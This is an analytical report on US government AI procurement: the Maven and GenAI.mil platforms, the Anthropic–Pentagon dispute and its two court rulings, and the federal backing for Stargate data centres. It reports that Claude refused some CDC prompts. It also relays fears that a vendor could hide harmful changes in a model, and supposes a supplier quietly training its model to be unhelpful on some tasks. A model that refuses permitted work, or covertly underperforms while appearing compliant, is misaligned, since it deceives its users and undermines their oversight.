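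The Pentagon's decisions in early 2026 fit this reading. On 9 March, ten days after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote a memo that would make Maven a *program of record*, an approved programme with its own place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Feinberg wanted stable funding for Maven. The department was committing to Maven for longer while removing the only frontier model that Maven used.

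Much more money is going to Maven than to the prototype agreements. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system for fiscal year 2027. Some of this presumably pays for models. But Palantir controls which models appear in its product, and it gains from having several compete for a place there. A frontier company that sells through Palantir will find it hard to use that position to influence the Pentagon, because Palantir has the closer relationship with the users.

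### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's office chatbots run on a separate platform, GenAI.mil, which launched on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. CDAO promised in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that more models would follow. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the War Department, but only Congress can change its legal name.) The platform is approved for Level 5 data and offers chat, searches of users' own documents and answers based on web searches.

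Gemini was the only choice on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil for almost nine months. The Pentagon announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2026, and in June *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the planned start date. The launch then slipped by about two months, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August. ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). It took more than six months to get from announcement to use on an unclassified network, even though the product was well known and OpenAI already worked with the Pentagon, so a less familiar supplier would probably take longer.

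The Pentagon had also planned to include Claude, but dropped the plan after its dispute with Anthropic. When ChatGPT and Grok were added, an official told Vincent (2026) that the department was building an architecture "that prevents AI vendor lock" (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In July 2025 the Pentagon had already given its commands access to several companies' models through an Army platform run by Ask Sage, the company that later protested GSA's one-dollar deals. But by early February 2026, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform while Gemini was still the only model on it, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

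Adoption was fast. Michael said the department had only 80,000 AI users in December. GenAI.mil passed a million users in two months and had almost 1.7 million in July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), out of a workforce of a little over 3 million. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth strongly encouraged adoption, telling every member of the department to log in and start using AI immediately. A pop-up message on the first day was so unusual that some Army staff wondered whether their computers had been hacked, a senior official told DefenseScoop.

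These counts include anyone who has ever used the platform, so they overstate how much the Pentagon relies on it. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", but that is hard to reconcile with the department's other figures. GenAI.mil had processed a little over 57 million prompts by late May, or about 350,000 a day since the launch, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Even if each user sent only one prompt a day, at most about 350,000 people could have used it on an average day. Michael's figure would require daily use in June to have been at least four times the earlier average.

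Use has probably grown a lot since then. In late September a Pentagon official reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If the department counted people who logged in that week, this is the best evidence so far that most of its staff use AI regularly. The report came less than a month after ChatGPT and Grok arrived, so curiosity about the new products may explain part of the increase.

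Michael's examples of how staff use the platform are mostly paperwork, such as writing job descriptions or drafting an annual report to Congress from uploaded documents. He said using it for the report could cut 200 hours of work to five. An office could go back to writing such reports without the platform if it still had the staff.

Switching chatbots is easy for this kind of task, since all three are on the same platform and accept the same documents. Customised agents are harder to move. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents by describing them in ordinary language (Kelly, 2026). By June the department had created more than 100,000 agents. Staff presumably built most of them on GenAI.mil with Google's tools, because neither ChatGPT nor Grok was available there yet. Many are probably little more than saved instructions, which take minutes to copy, but the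 Pentagon has not published how many carry out several steps.

The department is also retiring some older tools. According to CDAO, it was due to shut down GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, in June and move the function to GenAI.mil. The change replaces a search tool that the department controlled with one that depends on commercial models. It also saves the cost of running two systems, and it makes sense if the new search is better.

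### How quickly the Pentagon could replace a supplier

If Google suddenly withdrew from GenAI.mil, most staff could continue their work the same day with ChatGPT or Grok. The department would lose some agents and stored work, and it might have to limit use for a while if OpenAI and xAI lacked the capacity for another million users.

For classified work, the Pentagon can switch quickly only to a model that is already approved and connected to the system in question. Signing agreements with more companies is a necessary first step, but to have a working substitute, the Pentagon would also have to install a second model in Maven, test it on the same tasks and let analysts use it often enough to learn its mistakes. This costs money and seems wasteful while the first model works well, which may be one reason the department had not done it by the start of 2026.

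Approval gives a supplier a head start on classified networks, as it does in civilian agencies. If a rival needs 18 months to get approved, the approved supplier has that long to connect its model to more data and extend it to more tasks. The Pentagon can shorten this lead by speeding up approvals, and Stanley's office is testing AI tools for that purpose.

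## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon's main targeting system relied on Anthropic's model, and the department could not quickly replace it. Despite this dependence, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts reached opposite results under different laws.

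### Two restrictions and a deadline

Claude's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But the military terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that kill without human control. Judge Rita Lin described these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

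In autumn 2025, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept two. From December 2025 to March 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

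Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, formally finding it a security risk and barring it from some or all government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats make more sense as bargaining moves than as assessments of the product, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

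Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime. Shortly afterwards Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

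Michael then set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic went to court on 9 March.

### What each side argued

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and military commanders decide how to fight, within the limits of the law, and that a software company should not add limits of its own. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin described this as an offer to be flexible. A commander would still have good reason to object to phoning a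 supplier during an operation.

Michael also argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government cited two episodes as reasons to distrust Anthropic. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

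Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. It also said that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. It did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges in May that if the government distrusted Claude, it could simply stop buying it.

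The technical evidence strongly supported Anthropic on the question of whether it could interfere during an operation. The company had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon and the cloud provider tested each new version before it went into use. The two restrictions were therefore only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see whether the Pentagon was following them.

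In Lin's court, the government stopped defending its claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of Claude. That argument is more serious because nobody can inspect a large model and be certain how it will behave in every situation. Government lawyers called the models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model, but officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

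### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made two designations under separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. One was under Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, a Pentagon law from 2011. The other was under Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal purchasing more broadly. Challenges to Section 4713 designations go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in Lin's court in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors.

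| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2011 | 2018 |
| Possible source of the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Paused on 26 March 2026 | Left in force on 8 April 2026 |
| Main ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |
| Next step | Appeal expected | Request for rehearing, 13 October |

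Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in their posts, and Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not accept this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without the Pentagon treating them as a security problem. During that time, the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

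This is probably the most contestable part of her ruling. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one officials were punishing. In their April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit judges named a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus for the designation. Still, Michael had no need to mention the press if the contract terms were his only concern.

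Lin's other findings depend less on motive. She held that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns and let it respond before imposing the penalties. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she could not see how open disagreement over a contract fitted that definition. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules require. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters named none. The official in charge of intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so instead, while negotiating with the company. The government conceded that the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had no basis in law.

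Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and parts of the judgment did not apply to some agencies because they had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to pause the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. Whitford (2026) reported that at the May hearing one of the panel's judges, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach". But Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk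 Label* (2026) described the court as doubtful of Anthropic's case.

On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and held that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology.

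Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not fall", since the argument as written would have supported the majority.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. The 2018 law does not require the source of the risk to be an adversary, so the Pentagon did not have to portray an American company as an enemy. The appeals court also deferred much more to the Pentagon's judgement of the danger. But the two courts disagree about whether the fear of a sabotaged future model was reasonable. Lin thought the Pentagon could deal with that risk by testing each new version and refusing to install any it distrusted.

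The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI company that officials stopped trusting, because every developer can influence its own models. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* described the decision as a broad reading of the 2018 law that might make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

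Anthropic also told the court that Hegseth had denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency. A month earlier, in a case that Lin cited, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese company, notice before labelling it a "Chinese military company". The contrast is awkward for the government, although different laws governed the two cases.

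The rehearing request was still pending in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but they don't show how often it declines. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling in California.

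### Replacing Claude in military work

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The instruction also covered contractors' work for the department. Hegseth had said that Anthropic would keep supplying Claude for up to six months. As Anthropic pointed out in court, the Pentagon was requiring the company to keep providing Claude while forbidding contractors to use it. The long phase-out is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage, but it is consistent with Michael's admission that he could not easily switch to another model.

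It is unclear how far the removal got. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began taking Claude out of its systems. But the government later told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The government had good reason to describe its own contracts accurately, so its filing is probably more reliable, at least for the period when Lin's first order was in force. That order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the second designation stayed in effect throughout. Alder reported that on 3 September, two days after the removal deadline, Michael wrote on social media that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk".

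OpenAI was the first to step in, announcing a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break on 27 February. The agreement included what Amodei called a "safety layer" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He dismissed it as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his memo is poor evidence of how well the safeguards work. But it suggests that OpenAI's deal came with some form of protection, although the court record does not describe it.

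A company can protect against misuse by writing limits into the contract, as Anthropic did, or by training the model to refuse certain requests and adding software that blocks them. Hegseth's January policy rules out contract terms that forbid lawful uses. It does not obviously rule out these technical safeguards, though one that stopped a lawful military task would probably cause the same dispute.

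Google and xAI probably accepted the "any lawful use" term too. The Pentagon made it a condition for putting Claude on GenAI.mil, which now carries both companies' chatbots. Hegseth also told Amodei that the other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. This evidence is indirect, because Google's Gemini joined the platform a month before the January policy, and the companies' agreements for classified work may have different terms. If OpenAI accepted the term, it gave up its earlier ban on using its models for weapons.

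Under an "any lawful use" contract, laws and the Constitution still restrict what the military and intelligence agencies may do to Americans. But the government can change its own policies, and its lawyers usually decide first what the law allows. If an agency lawfully buys location records for a million people and wants to use a model to identify which of them attended a protest, a contract that bans mass surveillance would probably forbid it. Under an "any lawful use" contract, it would depend on whether the agency's lawyers approved, and the people affected might never find out.

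### Why other departments kept buying

Civilian agencies could return to Claude after 26 March, when Lin's first ruling suspended Trump's order. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic remained in place, but it concerned the Pentagon's own purchases and did not stop civilian agencies from buying Claude. Dunbar warned the appeals court that it could lead to wider exclusions. Some agencies continued to use or order Claude, and GSA agreed its new discount with Anthropic a month after the appeals court upheld the designation.

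By then Anthropic also had a new model, Mythos, with capabilities the government could not easily get elsewhere. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. It also put resources into securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers.

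On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, Amodei met senior White House officials and discussed "opportunities for collaboration" on Mythos. Lin cited news reports from about the same time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it.

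The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, while the department's leaders called the company an unacceptable risk. Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. That inference is fair for the White House but weaker for Michael or Hegseth, who may have disagreed with their colleagues. An official could also have believed Mythos was risky and still wanted it because he thought foreign hackers were a greater danger.

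Mythos explains the change at the White House and the NSA better than it explains ordinary purchases. Civilian offices were mostly buying Claude for drafting, coding and analysis, as they had done before the ban. The court order allowed them to buy it again, and staff had liked the product all along. Mythos may still have helped indirectly, since purchasing officials would be less nervous about a company whose chief executive had been invited to the White House.

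The government was still divided over Anthropic in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Bloomberg that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", and Michael posted his reminder about the designation the next day. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told Alder that this "seems contradictory because it is". Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thought the mixed messages might put off companies that feared becoming the administration's next target. The split also helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon could exclude it from military work but could not make departments that wanted Claude give it up.

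### How much power each side had

Few suppliers are in as strong a position as Anthropic was in February 2026. Because the Pentagon relied on Claude, it chose a phase-out instead of an immediate ban, and this reliance probably explains why Michael was still negotiating after the designation. But the Pentagon accepted neither restriction, and the January order prohibited the kind of term that Anthropic's existing agreements contained.

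The case is weaker evidence about a supplier that sets out to exploit dependence, because Anthropic never threatened to withdraw Claude immediately and offered to help the Pentagon stop using it. A company willing to cut off service might have won more, but it might also have faced an order under the Defense Production Act. Its main threat, withholding future versions, would have hurt the Pentagon only gradually.

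The government's power over Anthropic came mostly from its influence on other companies. Anthropic could easily have done without the small sum the Pentagon had initially committed under its 2025 agreement. But Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, including 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

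Even an order with no legal basis can lead contractors to drop Claude. Suppose a contractor earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and could replace Claude for $2 million. If it sees a 1% chance that keeping Claude will cost it a year of that revenue, the expected loss is $5 million, so it should switch. It doesn't have to believe that the order is lawful or that anyone will enforce it. After the appeals court's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

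The estimate of billions in losses is Anthropic's own, and the worst did not happen. The government cited news reports of growing revenue between April and June as evidence that the company had not suffered. Lin gave this little weight because her order had suspended most of the measures by then. She was probably right, but this also means that nobody knows how much the full ban would have cost. The courts did check the government, but they took four weeks to suspend the broad measures, long enough for agencies and contractors to start leaving, and they have not restored Anthropic's access to military work.

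Competition also weakened Anthropic's position. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force a company to comply or go without the best models. Instead, OpenAI signed its own deal within hours, and each company that supplied the Pentagon made it easier for the department to do without Anthropic. Anthropic still had some support from the industry in the appeals case, where employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief on its side, as did several technology trade associations.

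Another supplier that wants to limit military use now has good reason not to say so in public or write it into a contract. It may instead accept "any lawful use" and quietly train its model to be unhelpful with some tasks. The Pentagon would find this training much harder to detect than the two prohibitions in Anthropic's contract, and it is close to the hidden interference that Michael said he feared.

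## Stargate and other compute projects with government backing

The government put pressure on Anthropic mainly by making its customers nervous. It has more direct power over companies that build data centres, because data centres need land, permits and huge amounts of electricity. The best-known project is Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI. President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle. The headline figure of $500 billion was a target for private investment and included no US government money.

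### Who pays for Stargate

According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a new company would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and MGX would also provide initial capital. MGX is Abu Dhabi's AI investment vehicle, as Verdict noted, so some of the money would come from a foreign state.

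Funding came more slowly than the announcement suggested. The Decoder reported that by mid-2025 OpenAI and SoftBank had committed $18 billion each, while Oracle and MGX had made no concrete promises. The two known commitments came to about a third of the $100 billion. More than a year after the launch, the joint venture had no staff and was developing no data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued for months over who would control the sites. OpenAI signed separate deals with Oracle and others instead, and it now calls Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*.

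Under these deals, other companies pay for construction and OpenAI pays them later. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's directory entry on the site, *OpenAI*. OpenAI's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was only $46 million, and it had no debt. But it had promised to buy about $665 billion of goods and services, mostly computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. OpenAI has to earn or raise that money over many years, and if it can't, much of the loss will fall on Oracle, the developers and their lenders.

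### What was running by late 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had secured more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. One gigawatt is enough for roughly 750,000 homes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained that OpenAI had signed contracts for this capacity, but most of it did not exist yet. In *OpenAI Stargate*, the research group Epoch AI, which follows construction through satellite images and company filings, counted seven Stargate sites that month, of which only Abilene was operating.

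| Site | Planned power | Owner of the chips | Latest known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Oracle | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Oracle | Permit for full gas plant in November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Oracle | Frame of first building finished in October 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SoftBank | Under construction, no power in July 2026 |
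| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Oracle | Foundation work in April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Oracle | Foundation work in April 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | SoftBank | Some land cleared in April 2026 |

These figures include the power for cooling and lighting. The computers at Abilene use about 0.8 GW of the site's 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings began operating around the start of November, which would complete the original plan for the site at a cost of $31.2 billion. Abilene is now the third-largest known AI data centre, and OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model there.

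Abilene's cost of $31.2 billion is about 6% of the $500 billion target. At the same cost per gigawatt, the full $500 billion would pay for about 13 GW of computers. Total spending so far is higher than Abilene's cost because companies have also spent money on the unfinished sites. But to meet the target, they would still have to spend most of the $500 billion in the remaining two years of the original four.

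Work on the land at Abilene began in May 2024, before the White House launch of Stargate, so the launch cannot be the reason for the first buildings there. Crusoe applied for a permit for the site's power plant five months before the launch. Texas approved it in six days, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Federal support could have made more difference to the later sites.

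Crusoe finished the first two buildings in about a year, but the next two missed their March 2026 completion date by at least two months. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, cites a report that equipment problems took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. In March, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. An OpenAI executive said the company had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*.

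Other developers have had similar trouble. Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24, summarising a Financial Times report, wrote that developers had delayed, withdrawn or failed to get approval for at least 47 large US data centre projects that year. Oracle had also warned its partners that power might reach the New Mexico site late, though it kept its planned opening date. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, disputes claims of mass delays. Its forecast of the big cloud companies' own capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. Both accounts could be right if most of the troubled projects were due to open after 2026.

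### Federal land

The government's most visible contribution is land. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for AI data centres. The companies would have to pay for construction and supply clean power. Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 and dropped the clean power condition, but kept the idea of using federal land. By then the Energy Department had listed 16 possible sites.

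The largest deal so far is at a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth in southern Ohio. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy announced that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would develop a 10 GW data centre there, along with 10 GW of new power generation, mostly from natural gas (CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*). The department leases the land to a company affiliated with SB Energy. In return, SB Energy pays for new grid infrastructure and a faster clean-up of the old plant, according to the department's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio*.

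OpenAI has since agreed to take about 8 GW of computing capacity at the site, which extends onto private land. SB Energy will own and run the data centre under a 20-year lease, and OpenAI will start paying only when capacity is ready. The first 0.8 GW should arrive in 2028, mainly using existing power lines, and construction is due to continue until 2032. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, OpenAI's share would cost about $300 billion to build, so the land is a small part of the cost. The site is valuable because it is large, already has some power and water infrastructure, and has a landlord who wants the project to happen.

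Japan agreed to provide $33.3 billion in public money for the Ohio gas plants as part of a trade deal with the Trump administration. The plants are one of three energy projects to which Japan is contributing more than $100 billion in total, according to E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects*. US taxpayers don't pay for the plants, but the administration used its bargaining power over trade to get them built. Private financing is less certain. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which will fill the data centre with Nvidia's chips, and SB Energy has postponed its initial public offering.

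### Permits

Trump's July 2025 order also told agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres and the power plants and power lines that serve them. It applies, for example, to projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Agencies had to identify types of work that need no detailed environmental study and put qualifying projects on a public timetable. The Energy Department has linked the Portsmouth lease to this order and believes using federal land speeds up the project.

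Federal permits matter most when a project uses federal land or affects something that federal law protects. In Georgia, for instance, OpenAI needs permission from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill 72 acres of wetlands for a 3.2 GW campus. States and local governments make most of the other decisions, including those on land use and air pollution from gas plants, and the president cannot simply overrule them.

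Several Stargate sites have depended on state and local decisions. New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to the Doña Ana site in March 2026, and the town of Lordstown banned future data centres. For about two months in the autumn, Texas stopped issuing permits for gas plants at data centres. *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026) reported that the freeze might delay a final decision on a data centre for Microsoft until 2027.

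Texas resumed issuing permits in November and approved a 2.6 GW gas plant for the Stargate site in Shackelford County. The previous permit had covered less than half the power the campus needs. But state permitting can still delay a company that has the president's support. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during her campaign to pause all data centre permits until the state had new safeguards (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*).

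### Power, taxes, tariffs and export licences

A data centre usually gets its electricity from the local utility, which must check that the grid can carry the extra load and often has to build new lines. In Northern Virginia this can now take up to seven years, according to Cleanview. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked the federal energy regulator to write national rules for connecting very large users. OpenAI (2025) welcomed the move in a letter to the White House science office and called the existing state-by-state processes one of the biggest barriers to building.

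Many Stargate developers have avoided the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants, which costs a lot more. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the power plants but not the chips. A typical building without its own power plant costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt. A quick grid connection is worth less than the difference of about $9 billion, because a company on the grid still has to buy electricity. Even so, faster connections could easily save developers more than free land would.

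Tax law helps by letting companies deduct costs earlier. Under a law that Trump signed in July 2025, a business can deduct the full price of equipment such as servers in the year it starts using them. A company that buys $1 billion of servers and pays tax at 21% would save $210 million at once, instead of $42 million a year for five years. At a discount rate of 8% a year, those five annual savings are worth about $181 million today, so the faster deduction is worth about $29 million, or 3% of the price. A company needs taxable profits to benefit. OpenAI still spends more than it earns and owns little of the equipment, so it gains mostly if suppliers such as Oracle pass the saving on.

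In April 2025 the Trump administration exempted servers, chips and other computer equipment from its new tariffs on imports from most countries. A 10% tariff on $20 billion of imported equipment would have cost $2 billion. Because the president granted the exemption without Congress, a company that relied on it had reason to stay on good terms with him.

An American company needs export licences to build a data centre in some other countries, but not to build one in Texas. The Commerce Department must approve sales of the most advanced AI chips to places such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and it can attach conditions.

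These forms of help cost the Treasury little cash compared with a $500 billion subsidy, and some cost it nothing. But deductions and exemptions reduce federal revenue, and quicker environmental reviews may miss harm to people living nearby. Utility customers could also have to pay for lines and power plants if a data centre closes early. OpenAI promises that this won't happen in Ohio, where SB Energy is to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and new lines that serve the site.

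### The Genesis Mission

The government also wants to use the companies' computers and models for its own research. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that aims to double the productivity of American research with AI. The department is to build a single AI platform combining federal computing resources, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. It will also gather public data, results of federally funded research and privately owned data, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025).

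In December 2025, 24 organisations signed memorandums of understanding with the US Department of Energy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Meta was not among them. Such a memorandum normally records a plan to cooperate and does not oblige anyone to spend money. The companies had either answered a request for ideas or already had projects with the department's laboratories, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

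The department promised that the programme's products would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one company's technology. If one company's engineers spend years preparing the data for their own models, the data may be harder to protect from lock-in than the software. The memorandums are too general to show whether this will happen.

### The federal backstop

OpenAI came close to asking the government for direct financial support on 5 November 2025, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private investors and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop", which she described as a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper.

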